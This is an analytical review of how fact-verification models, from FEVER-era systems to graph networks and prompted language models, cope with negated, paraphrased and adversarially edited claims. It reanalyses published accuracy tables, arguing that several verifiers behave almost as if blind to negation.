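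The scores after simple negation are more revealing than the losses. Every system except Papelo scored between 49 and 58 per cent. DA with the annotators' evidence had classified 89 per cent of the original claims correctly, so if it had ignored "not", it would have scored at most about 11 per cent on the negated ones. It scored 57, so it did respond to the word. It may have used the FEVER shortcut of treating "not" as a sign of falsehood, which would give about 50 per cent if the negated claims were evenly split between supported and refuted. But Athene also scored 57 per cent, and Thorne and Vlachos found that it returned "supported" for most edited claims. Distinguishing these two behaviours would require separate accuracy scores for supported and refuted negated claims.

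Papelo defaulted to a different label, "not enough information". This was often right for the reworded claims, some of which had that label, but never for the negated ones. The default may come from how Papelo searched for evidence. It selected sentences with a classifier that judged whether they entailed the claim, and the share of the needed evidence it found fell from 68.7 to 48.5 per cent on edited claims. The other systems, which relied more on matching words, lost less than six percentage points. So some of Papelo's errors probably arose during the search, before it compared the claim with the evidence it had selected.

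### How many edited claims were sound

Thorne and Vlachos checked 300 edited claims by hand and accepted 90 per cent. Of the 30 they rejected, 21 used "it" for a person, a grammatical error that should not change the verdict.

*Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, the follow-up by Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, used 61 rules and checked labels as well as grammar. Annotators judged about 100 claims from each method without seeing the intended labels. They accepted 89.5 per cent of the rule-based claims, compared with 97 per cent of unedited FEVER claims. One failed edit turned "Chinatown's producer is a Gemini" into "There is a Gemini called Chinatown's producer". One of the rules changes "an American" to "that originated from outside the United States", which does not reliably reverse the label because an American singer may have been born abroad.

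Automatic methods did much worse. SEARs, a program that searches for rewording rules that change a model's verdict, produced acceptable claims between 50 and 62.5 per cent of the time. It often replaced "a" with "the" or deleted "only", and either edit can change a claim's meaning. A program that substituted words from a thesaurus and then translated the claim into another language and back produced acceptable claims only 34 per cent of the time.

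To take account of these failures, Thorne and colleagues defined the potency of an attack as

potency = c × average over systems of (1 − FEVER score)

where c is the share of acceptable claims. The FEVER score counts a verdict as correct only if the system also returns a full set of evidence sentences, except when the answer is "not enough information". Before the correction, the thesaurus program looked slightly stronger than the rules, at 65.6 per cent against 63.2. Multiplying by c reduced it to 22.3 per cent, against 56.5 for the rules. Unedited claims scored 43.5.

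The correction makes attacks comparable, but it does not remove the faulty claims from any system's score. If 10.5 per cent of the claims are faulty, they can account for at most 10.5 points of a system's loss. On the rule-based claims, Athene lost 30.7 points of accuracy, HexaF 23.3, NSMN 19.9 and Papelo 18.3, so all four also failed on many sound claims. The two baselines lost 9.1 and 12.4 points, which is too close to that limit to be strong evidence of the same failure.

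The check has no separate figure for negated claims. In Thorne and Vlachos's sample, about 60 per cent of the claims had kept their meaning. If the later sample had a similar mix and all its faulty claims were negated, about a quarter of its negated claims were faulty. DA and ESIM lost 31 to 40 points on negated claims even with the annotators' evidence, so bad editing would not explain the whole loss even in that extreme case.

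Thorne and colleagues also ranked the systems by resilience, their average FEVER score over all the attacks, weighted towards attacks that produced more acceptable claims. Papelo came first with 58.7 per cent and Athene last of the four with 44.0. But in the earlier breakdown by type of edit, Papelo had the lowest accuracy of any system on negated claims. Papelo's default answer raised its resilience score, because a third of the test claims had that label and needed no evidence.

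### The FEVER 2.0 competition

*The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition in which some teams built verifiers, others wrote claims to defeat them, and a final round allowed repairs. The organisers checked the submitted claims themselves and accepted 82.3 per cent of those produced by a version of the rules, a lower share than in either earlier check. They accepted between 64.7 and 84.8 per cent of the claims from the three qualifying teams.

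The attacks mostly used claims that need several pieces of evidence, arithmetic, or reasoning about dates, and the results do not list negation as a separate type. None of the eight systems returned both the right label and the right evidence for any of one team's 38 acceptable claims about the relative size of places.

In the competition, the DOMLIN team's system, which was newer than Papelo and built on BERT, had a FEVER score on ordinary claims 11 points higher than Papelo's (68.5 against 57.4 per cent), but its resilience was slightly lower (35.8 against 37.3 per cent). The stronger encoder evidently did not bring a matching gain on the hostile claims, though Papelo's tendency to answer "not enough information" may again have helped it. The only team to submit a repaired system added a better search for linked evidence and arithmetic rules for dates, which raised its resilience from 32.9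 to 36.6 per cent.

### Fake news detectors without evidence

In *An Adversarial Benchmark for Fake News Detection Models*, Flores and Hao (2022) tested classifiers that receive no evidence and judge a text from its wording and what they learned in training. Flores and Hao trained one BERT classifier on LIAR, a set of politicians' statements with PolitiFact's six ratings merged into two labels, and another on a Kaggle collection of news articles from the 2016 US presidential election.

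Besides negating texts, they swapped the names of Republican and Democratic politicians, which should make a true statement false, and removed adverbs such as "totally" from false statements, which should not change the label. For each edit, they measured the label-flip rate (the share of texts whose predicted label changed) and the average change in the predicted probability that the text is fake.

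| Edit | LIAR: labels flipped | LIAR: change in probability | Kaggle: labels flipped | Kaggle: change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 15.5% | +0.021 | 0.3% | −0.0001 |
| Party reversal | 20.0% | +0.052 | 4.0% | +0.014 |
| Adverbs removed | 0.0% | +0.027 | 0.9% | −0.008 |

The average change in probability is hard to interpret for negation. Suppose a perfect detector raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9 for a true claim that becomes false, and lowers it from 0.9 to 0.1 for a false claim that becomes true. The average change is zero, although both labels flipped. The flip rate avoids this problem. A perfect detector would have a flip rate near 100 per cent for negation.

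The LIAR classifier flipped more labels than the Kaggle one. Flores and Hao suggest that LIAR's statements are more factual and less polarised, so a model can learn more about facts from them. But the LIAR classifier was only 57.5 per cent accurate with two labels, while the Kaggle classifier reached 98.8 per cent. A classifier that is close to guessing probably gives many texts a probability near 0.5, where a small change can flip the label, so the LIAR classifier's higher flip rate is weak evidence that it understood negation better.

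The negated texts are also doubtful. Flores and Hao used a script that finds sentences with a third-person singular subject and adds or removes "not" after verbs such as "is", "was" and "should". Package Control's *NegateSentence* page describes the script as a text-editor plugin for simple English sentences in the present tense, useful for writing test cases. Political statements are often in the past tense and use other verbs, and news articles contain many sentences the script can't edit. Flores and Hao acknowledge that it may not negate a text completely, but assume that it changes the meaning enough to affect the prediction. They don't report checking the results by hand or counting how many texts changed. If the script left many texts nearly intact, a low flip rate would partly reflect correct behaviour.

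*This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) presents a more careful tool. It parses the sentence, finds the main verb and adds "did not" or "does not" where English needs it, so "I enjoyed it" becomes "I did not enjoy it".

By contrast, Flores and Hao checked the party-reversal statements by hand and kept only true ones that changing the name would make false. They conclude from the higher flip rates that the classifiers are more sensitive to relations between particular words than to the grammar of negation. The difference between 15.5 and 20.0 per cent could also come from the quality of the edits. Flores and Hao concede that the classifiers may have passed the adverb test only because they barely respond to any edit.

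### FactEval

In *FACTEVAL*, Mamta and Cocarascu (2025) extended this kind of testing to language models that answer from a prompt. They applied 16 edits to FEVER's 9,999 test claims and left the evidence unchanged. They tested a BERT model they had trained on FEVER and three small language models: Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Gemma (7 billion). They gave the language models instructions alone, six worked examples, or a request to reason step by step. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and the language model results are for instructions alone.

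| Edit | BERT | Llama | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0 | 57.4 | 72.7 | 77.4 |
| "did not" → "didn't" and similar | 81.4 | 47.6 | 70.3 | 75.7 |
| "didn't" → "did not" and similar | 81.8 | 47.3 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
| Synonyms for adjectives | 81.4 | 46.8 | 69.7 | 74.3 |
| Words in random order | 73.2 | 35.7 | 60.3 | 65.0 |
| Typing errors | 75.0 | 44.2 | 67.0 | 72.1 |
| Swapped letters | 71.9 | 39.1 | 65.7 | 70.4 |
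| Digits for letters ("M3xican"), heavier setting | 48.7 | 37.5 | 46.6 | 50.9 |

All of FactEval's edits are supposed to keep the label, so it doesn't test whether a verifier reverses its verdict when a claim is negated. The closest edit changes how "not" is written in a claim, which tests whether the verdict stays the same.

Even those results are suspicious. Writing out contractions can only affect claims that contain one, so at least one claim in eight would need a contraction for BERT to lose 12 points this way. BERT's accuracy also fell to between 81.2 and 81.8 per cent for six different edits, including writing numbers as words and repeating a word. With worked examples, Gemma's accuracy fell from 61.3 to 49.4 per cent when contractions were written out, but only to 58.0 when a letter was repeated. A likely explanation is that the edited claims differed from the originals in some other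 way. In one example of swapped letters, "Russia" is also missing its capital letter. If this explanation is right, about 81 per cent is a fairer starting point for BERT than 94, and the results are weak evidence of how the systems handle "not" or synonyms.

The heavier spelling edits still reduced BERT's score a lot from that lower starting point, but some of them change the facts. In one example, swapping digits turned "1997 was the year No Way Out was released" into a claim about 1979. The label stayed "supported", so Llama and Gemma were marked wrong for answering "refuted". The synonym edit turned the film title "A good Day to Die Hard" into "A nice Day to Die Hard". Putting words in random order can also change who did what to whom.

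Mamta and Cocarascu also retrained BERT with edited claims added to its training data. Its accuracy rose from 48.7 to 77.1 per cent on claims with letters replaced by digits, and stayed at 93.0 per cent on unedited claims. Accuracy did not improve on claims with swapped letters. The gain on claims with digits came without any change to the network and is far larger than the differences in accuracy between the four models on that edit.

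### Which differences between architectures remain

The difference between Athene and Papelo is probably real. Athene ended higher on complex negation, at 53.0 per cent to Papelo's 30.0, but lower on reworded claims, at 40.3 per cent to 58.6. Faulty claims are unlikely to produce such large gaps in opposite directions, and the systems' default answers explain both gaps. Papelo's difficulty in finding evidence for reworded claims also looks like an effect of its design, since it was the only system that chose sentences with an entailment classifier.

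Neither difference shows that one architecture handles "not" better than another. The cleanest comparison is between DA, which matches words without regard to order, and ESIM, which processes them in sequence, when both are given the annotators' evidence. Their losses on simple negation were only 1.4 points apart. The gap on complex negation was 7 points, but faulty claims could account for it.

The later studies cannot answer the question. Flores and Hao used the same network throughout, and FactEval compares a BERT trained on FEVER with language models that were only prompted. The ranking of the language models also depends on the prompt. Gemma scored 5 points higher than Mistral with instructions alone but 23 points lower with worked examples. None of these studies scored each claim together with its negation, so none reports pair accuracy. Wu and colleagues later ran negated and paraphrased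 versions of the same Snopes and PolitiFact claims through several architectures.

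## Graph-based verifiers and negated claims

GET, one of the architectures that Wu and colleagues tested, turns the claim and its evidence into graphs of linked words. Other verifiers link whole sentences, or take their evidence from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between people, places and things. The word "not" enters these designs at different points, so it could be lost in different ways.

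### How GET processes a claim

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence-aware Fake News Detection with Graph Neural Networks*, designed GET for the long web articles that serve as evidence for Snopes and PolitiFact claims. Two relevant passages may be far apart in an article, but GET gives each distinct word a single node, so passages that share a word such as "Taliban" end up close together in the graph. GET creates links by sliding a window along the text and connecting the word at its centre to the others inside it. Their code uses a three-word window, which links each word to the ones just before and after it.

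Each node starts with a GloVe vector, a ready-made list of 300 numbers that is the same for a word in any sentence. GET then updates each word's vector, H_i, from its neighbours:

a_i = Σ_j Ã_ij W_a H_j

z_i = σ(W_z a_i + U_z H_i + b_z)

r_i = σ(W_r a_i + U_r H_i + b_r)

H̃_i = tanh(W_h a_i + U_h(r_i ⊙ H_i) + b_h)

Ĥ_i = z_i ⊙ H̃_i + (1 − z_i) ⊙ H_i

The weight Ã_ij is zero unless words i and j have a link, and it is smaller for words with many links. The first line is a weighted sum over the words linked to word i. The function σ produces gate values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gate r_i controls how much of the word's old vector goes into a candidate vector H̃_i, and z_i controls how much of the candidate replaces the old vector. Training sets the matrices W and U and the vectors b.

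GET applies this update once to the claim, so information travels only one link. It then averages the claim's word vectors into a single claim vector, h_c. For the evidence, it runs the update, discards the 40 per cent of words that it scores as most redundant, and runs the update again. An attention step compares each remaining evidence word with the claim vector:

α_j = softmax_j( tanh([H_ej ; h_c] W_c) W_p )

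The evidence vector is the sum of the word vectors H_ej weighted by α_j. A second attention step of the same kind combines up to 30 articles. A classifier then predicts the verdict from the claim vector and the combined evidence vector.

### How GET could lose "not"

Xu and colleagues did not test negated claims, but their equations suggest where "not" could lose its effect. In the flipped claim "McCain does not oppose repeal of the death tax", "not" is one of nine nodes and links only to "does" and "oppose". After one update, it has affected only their vectors and its own. The vectors for "of", "the", "death" and "tax" are the same as in the original claim. Averaging then gives each node a ninth of the weight.

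This dilutes "not" without erasing it, since a classifier can respond to a small but consistent shift. It is harder to make the effect of that shift depend on the evidence. Xu and colleagues describe the final classifier as a multi-layer perceptron, which could do this, but their equation for it has only one layer, which adds up weighted entries from the claim and evidence vectors. If the equation is right, the change that "not" makes to the claim vector moves the score for "true" by the same amount whether the evidence supports the original claim or contradicts it. That can lower the score of every negated claim, but it can't reverse both true and false verdicts. Only the attention step could do that, by selecting different evidence words for the negated claim, even though a claim and its negation need the same evidence.

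GET also has little data for learning how "not" changes a claim's meaning. Its GloVe vectors contain no information about how words combine, and the two datasets have only 4,341 and 3,568 claims. Xu and colleagues don't report how many claims contain a negation.

Some text-processing programs delete common function words, which would remove "not" before the graph is built. Neither the paper nor the instructions for the code mention such a step. In Xu and colleagues' examples, GET discards words like "it" and "by" from the evidence graph as redundant, so function words do reach the graph, and "not" probably does too. GET could then drop "not" from an evidence sentence such as "McCain did not vote for repeal", because most of the words it discards are adverbs, conjunctions and pronouns, and "not" is an adverb. GET never discards words from the claim.

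In an experiment that bears on this indirectly, Xu and colleagues varied the number of updates to the claim graph from zero to three. The scores changed little, though one update did slightly better than the alternatives. With no updates, the claim vector is an average of GloVe vectors, and "not" has no connection to any particular word. GET can evidently score about as well on ordinary claims without representing what "not" applies to. Xu and colleagues attribute the small differences to the claims being short, averaging about six words on Snopes and eight on PolitiFact.

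GET receives some information that doesn't depend on the claim's wording. It adds a vector for each article's publisher and, on PolitiFact, one for the person who made the claim. If it learns that a politician's claims are usually false, that association will push it towards "false" both before and after someone inserts "not".

### KGAT and CO-GAT: claim and evidence in each node

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-grained Fact Verification with Kernel Graph Attention Network*, built KGAT for FEVER claims that need several pieces of evidence. It retrieves five sentences per claim and makes a node for each, containing the claim, the Wikipedia page title and the sentence. BERT produces a vector for each token in this text, and the classification token's vector becomes the node's starting vector. Every node is linked to every other.

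To pass information from node q to node p, KGAT computes the cosine similarity M_ij between each token i in q and each token j in p. It summarises the similarities for token i with 21 functions called kernels:

K_k(M_i) = log Σ_j exp( −(M_ij − μ_k)² / 2δ_k² )

Each kernel gives a soft count of the tokens in p whose similarity to token i is close to a set value μ_k, and δ_k determines how close they have to be. From these counts KGAT computes a weight for each token in q, and the weighted sum of q's token vectors is the message to p. A further attention step weights the messages from different nodes. KGAT then joins the result to p's starting vector and predicts a label from the two together. The final verdict combines the predictions of all the nodes:

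P(y|G) = Σ_p P(y|n_p, G) P(n_p|G)

Here G is the whole graph and P(n_p|G) is the weight of node p. KGAT computes this weight with similar kernels that compare the claim with the evidence sentence.

Every node contains the claim, so "not" appears in all five, and BERT can relate it to the evidence sentence before any graph step. The starting vector also goes directly into the label prediction, so the graph can't average the word away as GET might. On this reading of the equations, KGAT's handling of "not" depends mainly on its text encoder. If BERT produces almost the same vectors with and without "not", the later steps have little information for recovering the difference. If BERT has learned FEVER's shortcut, the later steps would not remove it either, because "did not" is in every node and all five predictions will lean towards "refuted". One could check this account by comparing the node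 vectors for a claim and its negation before and after the graph steps.

The overall results also suggest that the text encoder accounts for most of the performance. KGAT with the smaller BERT reached a FEVER score of 69.4 per cent, compared with 68.5 for an earlier verifier that used the same encoder without a graph.

CO-GAT, which Lan, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Multi-Evidence based Fact Verification via A Confidential Graph Neural Network*, uses the same kind of node but tries to stop irrelevant evidence from spreading through the graph. A text encoder such as ELECTRA or RoBERTa produces a vector h_p for each claim and evidence pair and another, h_b, for the claim alone. CO-GAT estimates the probability s that the evidence is useful and mixes the two:

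h̃_p = s h_p + (1 − s) h_b

If s is 0.2, four fifths of the new vector comes from the claim alone, the kind of input that a claim-only model uses. When the search finds poor evidence for a negated claim, CO-GAT might therefore rely on "did not" and predict "refuted". However, Lan and colleagues found that it tends to predict "not enough information" when uncertain, which would limit this effect.

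### FactKG: evidence that only affirms

Most knowledge graphs contain only positive facts. DBpedia, which researchers extracted from Wikipedia, stores each fact as a triple of two entities and a relation, such as (AIDAstella, shipBuilder, Meyer Werft) for a cruise ship and the German company that built it. It has no triple for "Samsung did not build AIDAstella", so a verifier has to infer that claim from the triple that names Meyer Werft as the builder. For "Apple did not have a parent company", there is no such triple to infer from, and the verifier has to check that no parent-company link exists.

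Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *FACTKG*, created 108,674 claims that a verifier can check against DBpedia, with the labels supported and refuted. They treat a missing fact as false, although DBpedia may simply be incomplete. Of these claims, 15,613 (14.4 per cent) belong to a separate negation category. Kim and colleagues made them in several ways:

- For claims about a single fact, they used the text generator from CrossAug to write 100 opposing claims. They kept only those that contained a negation and all the original names, and that a RoBERTa classifier judged to contradict the original in both directions. The label then reversed.
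- For claims that combine several facts, they gave the language model GPT-J 16 examples and had it insert negations in different places. The label depends on which part of the claim the negation covers.
- For claims that something exists, they used templates such as "did not have a".
- For claims that leave an entity unnamed, such as "built by a company, not in New York", GPT-J again added the negation, and they checked DBpedia for a path that fitted the claim.

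The RoBERTa filter may make the negated claims easier for similar encoders, because it removes those that RoBERTa failed to recognise as contradictions.

The claims with several facts test scope, but some of their labels are doubtful. Meyer Werft built AIDAstella in Papenburg, and Kim and colleagues label variants of that claim as follows:

| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| AIDAstella was built by Meyer Werft in New York. | Refuted |
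| AIDAstella was not built by Meyer Werft in New York. | Refuted |
| AIDAstella was built by Meyer Werft, not in New York. | Supported |
| AIDAstella was not built by Meyer Werft, not in New York. | Refuted |

Most people would probably call the second claim true, since the ship was built somewhere else. The dataset's rule applies "not" only to the builder and treats the New York location as a separate, false assertion. A verifier trained on FactKG can learn this convention, but one that reads the sentence normally will be scored as wrong.

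FactKG also has claims that reverse the label without the word "not". "I wish that Obama was president" presupposes that he wasn't, so Kim and colleagues give it the opposite label to "Obama was president".

### Accuracy on the negated claims

Kim and colleagues adapted GEAR, an earlier graph-based verifier, to FactKG. One BERT classifier predicts which relations matter to the claim, and another predicts how many links to follow from each entity. A program then looks for a path that reaches another entity in the claim, and picks a path at random if there is none. GEAR turns the paths into text and encodes them together with the claim, so a text encoder processes "not" alongside the evidence, as in KGAT. With a negated claim, if no path links the ship to Samsung, GEAR gets a random path that may happen to name the real builder, and no indication that the link is missing.

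A year later, *Fact or Fiction?* (Opsahl, 2024) compared a graph network with a fine-tuned BERT. Both received every triple that includes an entity from the claim. BERT took the triples as text after the claim, so its attention could compare "not" directly with words in the evidence. The graph network, a version of QA-GNN, encoded the claim with one BERT and the entities and relations with another, whose weights stayed fixed. It scaled each entity's vector by its similarity to the claim, passed information along the links in two layers, averaged the nodes, and only then joined the average to the claim vector. The word "not" could therefore affect the graph only by changing how much each entity's vector was scaled.

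The table shows accuracy in per cent by type of claim.

| Verifier | One fact | Several facts | Existence | Unnamed entity | Negation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Claim only* | | | | | | |
| BERT (Kim and colleagues) | 69.6 | 63.3 | 61.8 | 70.1 | 63.6 | 65.2 |
| BlueBERT | 60.0 | 60.2 | 59.9 | 57.8 | 58.9 | 59.9 |
| Flan-T5, without training on FactKG | 62.2 | 69.7 | 55.3 | 60.7 | 55.0 | 62.7 |
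| BERT (Opsahl) | 67.7 | 67.5 | 62.5 | 73.3 | 64.2 | 69.0 |
| *With evidence* | | | | | | |
| GEAR | 83.2 | 77.7 | 81.6 | 68.8 | 79.4 | 77.7 |
| QA-GNN | 79.1 | 74.4 | 83.4 | 74.7 | 79.6 | 78.1 |
| BERT | 97.4 | 97.5 | 97.3 | 80.3 | 92.5 | 93.5 |

Opsahl also reports precision and recall, which imply that about 46 per cent of the negated test claims are supported. Always answering "refuted" would therefore score about 54 per cent on them. Claim-only BERT scores about ten points higher, so the wording still helps predict the label, but "not" is a much weaker sign of falsehood than in FEVER. BlueBERT, which was pretrained on biomedical text instead of Wikipedia, does worse than BERT, so some of BERT's advantage may come from facts it learned in pretraining.

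With evidence, BERT correctly labels 91.7 per cent of the supported negated claims. A verifier that treated "not" as a sign of falsehood would get these claims wrong. An ordinary text encoder can evidently learn to use "not" when its training claims include thousands of negations with fairly balanced labels. The test claims come from the same generators as the training claims, so BERT might do less well on negations that people wrote. Nobody scored the negated claims together with their originals, so the pair accuracy is unknown.

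The graph network is 13 points behind BERT on negated claims, a smaller gap than on claims about one fact (18 points) or several facts (23 points). It also scores slightly higher on negated claims than it does on average. These results don't suggest that negation is a particular weakness of the graph. They also reflect differences in training, since Opsahl kept the encoder for the graph's words fixed to save time, and the graph network trained in 1.5 hours compared with ten for BERT.

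The graph network and BERT were almost equally accurate on negation, at 74.1 and 74.6 per cent, when given triples that directly link two entities in the claim. The comparison favours the graph network, because when a claim had no such triples, Opsahl gave the graph network the larger set and gave BERT nothing.

### A conflicting result from 2026

Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness (2026), in *Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization*, repeated Opsahl's comparison and got a very different result for the graph network. BERT scored 91.7 per cent on negated claims, close to Opsahl's figure, but QA-GNN scored 50.6. A variant that used attention to combine the claim vector with the averaged graph scored 48.4. Both scores are below the 54 per cent that a verifier would get by always answering "refuted".

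Upadhyay and colleagues suggest two reasons. Information passes only along links that exist, so the network has difficulty recognising that one is missing. Averaging the nodes also prevents it from comparing individual words in the claim and the evidence, which BERT can do. Both points are plausible, but they apply equally to Opsahl's version, which scored 79.6. Upadhyay and colleagues also count 1,022 negated claims in the test set instead of 1,314, but BERT's score barely changed, so this probably isn't the explanation either. A difference in implementation or training seems more likely.

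Opsahl's results for existence claims also count against the first reason. To reject a false claim that a company had a successor, a verifier has to recognise that the graph contains no such link. Opsahl's precision and recall imply that QA-GNN rejected about 78 per cent of the false existence claims.

Upadhyay and colleagues also trained a classifier on 29 hand-made features, such as the number of links in the graph and whether it contains the claim's entities. It scored 66.5 per cent overall but 41.1 per cent on negated claims. The features describe the graph and its relation types, so the classifier has little or no way to detect "not" and tends to give a negated claim the same verdict as the original. QA-GNN's claim vector includes the word, but the model did only slightly better than chance at best in this experiment.

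### Programs with an explicit "not"

A different approach treats negation as a logical operation instead of encoding it in a vector. In *Fact Verification on Knowledge Graph via Programmatic Graph Reasoning*, Hao and Wu (2025) had a language model translate each claim into a short program, a method they call PGR. In one example, the claim is that Agra Airport is in a country whose leader is not Narendra Modi. The program searches for the country, checks whether the graph names Modi as its leader, and reverses the answer with "not".

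If the program is right, this last step can't fail. But the language model can still put "not" in the wrong place, or the search can miss a fact because DBpedia uses another name for the relation. The program then treats the missing fact as false, and "not" turns that into a wrong verdict of "true".

*DARE* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for both PGR and KG-GPT, in which a language model compares the claim with selected facts without writing a program. The paper's own method, also called DARE, has a language model retrieve facts, argue both for and against the claim, and give each side a confidence score. If the scores differ by less than 0.5, the model looks for more facts, for up to five rounds. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

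| Method | Language model | All claims | Negated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-GPT | GPT-4o-mini | 67.0 | 59.2 |
| PGR | GPT-4o-mini | 72.6 | 57.3 |
| KG-GPT | DeepSeek-V3 | 77.4 | 61.1 |
| PGR | DeepSeek-V3 | 84.2 | 78.2 |
| KG-GPT | GPT-4o | 78.6 | 81.0 |
| PGR | GPT-4o | 86.8 | 81.2 |
| DARE | Qwen3-8B | 88.1 | 88.9 |

PGR's explicit "not" gives it a large advantage over KG-GPT on negated claims with DeepSeek-V3, but none with GPT-4o-mini and almost none with GPT-4o. Changing the language model makes as much difference as changing the method. Li and colleagues attribute PGR's lower accuracy on negated claims to programs that search for missing links instead of interpreting the claim's meaning. They attribute DARE's improvement to arguing both sides. Removing that step lowers DARE's overall accuracy by 24.9 points, but they don't report the loss for negated claims separately.

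Opsahl's BERT is more accurate than DARE on FactKG, both overall and on negated claims, but Li and colleagues leave it out of their comparison and call DARE's overall result the best. BERT was trained on roughly 12,000 negated claims, from which it could learn FactKG's conventions about scope, while DARE had no examples and PGR had 12. A program that interprets "was not built by Meyer Werft in New York" in the ordinary way returns "true", which is an error under FactKG's labels.

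## Negated Snopes and PolitiFact claims: four models fail alike

Xu and colleagues tested GET only on unedited Snopes and PolitiFact claims. Two years later, Wu and colleagues tested GET and three other verifiers (MAC, BERT and RoBERTa) on flipped and paraphrased versions as well. The four process text differently, yet each one's accuracy fell to almost exactly what it would be if it never changed its verdict after an edit.

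### The two datasets

Popat, Mukherjee and colleagues (2018), in *DeClarE*, released both datasets, one of online rumours from Snopes and one of political statements from PolitiFact.

| | Snopes | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 1,164 | 1,867 |
| False claims | 3,177 | 1,701 |
| Articles used as evidence | 29,242 | 29,556 |

Popat and colleagues entered each PolitiFact claim into a search engine and took the top 30 results, discarding articles from the two fact-checking sites. From each remaining article they kept the 100-word passage most similar to the claim, based on shared words and the similarity of average word vectors. A passage that denies a claim can score as high as one that affirms it.

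The claims are missing many small words. PolitiFact's "McCain opposes repeal of the death tax" appears as "Mccain opposes repeal death tax", and one Snopes claim reads "Photograph shows bathroom unusually painted floor".

MultiFC, the dataset used in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, also has claims from Snopes and PolitiFact, but it is a separate collection with ten Google search snippets per claim.

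### Adding a flip and a paraphrase

Wu and colleagues extended the test sets by adding one flipped and one paraphrased version of every claim, keeping the same evidence. They made these edits in two ways. In the rule-based version, a program removed a negation if the claim had one and otherwise tried to add one. PEGASUS, a text generator, wrote the paraphrase. In the other version, they used one prompt to have ChatGPT reverse the claim's meaning by adding negation, with the McCain claim as an example, and another to have it rewrite the claim in a different style.

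MAC, which Vo and Lee introduced in *Hierarchical Multi-head Attentive Network for Evidence-aware Fake News Detection*, processes the claim and each article word by word in both directions. It averages the claim's word vectors and uses attention to select words and then articles. GET uses graphs of linked words instead. Wu and colleagues used the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa. None of the four models had trained on edited claims. The table shows macro F1 scores, and the extended sets use ChatGPT's edits.

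| Verifier | Snopes, original | Snopes, extended | PolitiFact, original | PolitiFact, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 78.7 | 58.8 | 68.6 | 55.4 |
| GET | 80.0 | 58.7 | 69.1 | 56.5 |
| BERT | 72.8 | 54.4 | 62.8 | 53.6 |
| RoBERTa | 72.2 | 54.2 | 62.1 | 53.1 |

With the rule-based edits, every score was within 1.2 points of the one shown. Wu and colleagues also gave ChatGPT the claims and evidence and asked for verdicts, and it scored 58.5 on the extended Snopes set and 58.4 on the PolitiFact one. They don't report its scores on the original claims, so it's unclear how much the edits affected it.

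### What a blind classifier would score

Wu and colleagues conclude that the verifiers are not sensitive enough to meaning. Their published scores allow a more exact comparison, which they did not make themselves. Suppose a verifier is blind to both kinds of edit, so that it gives all three versions of a claim the same verdict. If its accuracy on the original claims is a, it is also a on the paraphrases, whose labels stay the same, and 1 − a on the flips, whose labels reverse. If each kind of claim makes up a third of the extended set, its overall accuracy is

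(a + a + (1 − a)) / 3 = (1 + a) / 3

Wu and colleagues report micro F1, which equals accuracy when every claim has exactly one label. The table compares the prediction with their results, as percentages.

| Dataset | Verifier | Original claims | Predicted if blind | Observed, ChatGPT edits | Observed, rule-based edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snopes | MAC | 83.3 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 60.6 |
| Snopes | GET | 84.6 | 61.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 |
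| Snopes | BERT | 78.5 | 59.5 | 59.6 | 59.5 |
| Snopes | RoBERTa | 77.8 | 59.3 | 58.7 | 58.9 |
| PolitiFact | MAC | 69.1 | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.2 |
| PolitiFact | GET | 69.4 | 56.5 | 56.7 | 57.1 |
| PolitiFact | BERT | 63.1 | 54.4 | 54.1 | 55.2 |
| PolitiFact | RoBERTa | 65.3 | 55.1 | 53.8 | 54.0 |

The prediction is within a point of the result in every case except RoBERTa on PolitiFact, where the accuracy of 65.3 is probably a misprint. RoBERTa's F1 scores of 64.6 for true claims and 59.7 for false claims imply an accuracy of about 62.3, which would lower the prediction to 54.1.

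MAC and GET add a smaller uncertainty. Their scores on the original claims match, to the decimal, those in the papers that introduced the two models, so Wu and colleagues may have copied the scores instead of measuring them again. If the versions they ran did slightly better or worse, the prediction would change by a third of the difference.

The formula also accounts for the similar accuracy of the four verifiers. GET is 6.8 points more accurate than RoBERTa on the original Snopes claims. If neither model detects the changes in meaning, that lead should shrink to a third, or 2.3 points. With ChatGPT's edits, the observed lead is 2.1 points. For comparison, a program that always answered "false" would be right on 57.7 per cent of the extended Snopes set.

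### Why the totals don't prove blindness

The totals fit a verifier that ignores negation, but they would also fit other failures. For GET on Snopes, the accuracies on flips and paraphrases must add up to about 98 per cent. They could be 13 and 85 per cent if GET ignored negation, or 38 and 60 per cent if it responded to some negations and got many paraphrases wrong. A verifier that ignores negation is right on exactly half of the edited claims, so random guessing would give nearly the same total. With ChatGPT's edits, all four verifiers are right on between 48 and 51 per cent of the edited claims.

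The separate F1 scores for true and false claims narrow this down, because they reveal how often each verifier answered "true". If e is the share of wrong verdicts, F the F1 score for "true" and t the share of claims labelled true, the share of "true" answers is

eF/(1 − F) + e − t

The following estimates for ChatGPT's edits come from applying this to the original and extended Snopes sets, then subtracting the original claims from the total.

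| Verifier | "True" answers, original claims | "True" answers, edited claims |
|---|---|---|
| MAC | 27% | 45% |
| GET | 26% | 40% |
| BERT | 28% | 22% |
| RoBERTa | 28% | 26% |

A verifier unaffected by negation would have the same share in both columns. MAC must therefore have changed its verdict on at least 18 per cent of the edited claims, and GET on at least 14 per cent. The real figures could be higher, since changes in opposite directions cancel out. BERT and RoBERTa look less affected, though some of their changes may also have cancelled out.

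A sound verifier would label half of the edited claims "true", since each claim has one edited version labelled true and one labelled false. MAC and GET moved towards that proportion, but their accuracy on the edited claims stayed just below 50 per cent, so their changes of verdict were wrong slightly more often than right. They evidently responded to something in the edits other than whether the meaning had changed.

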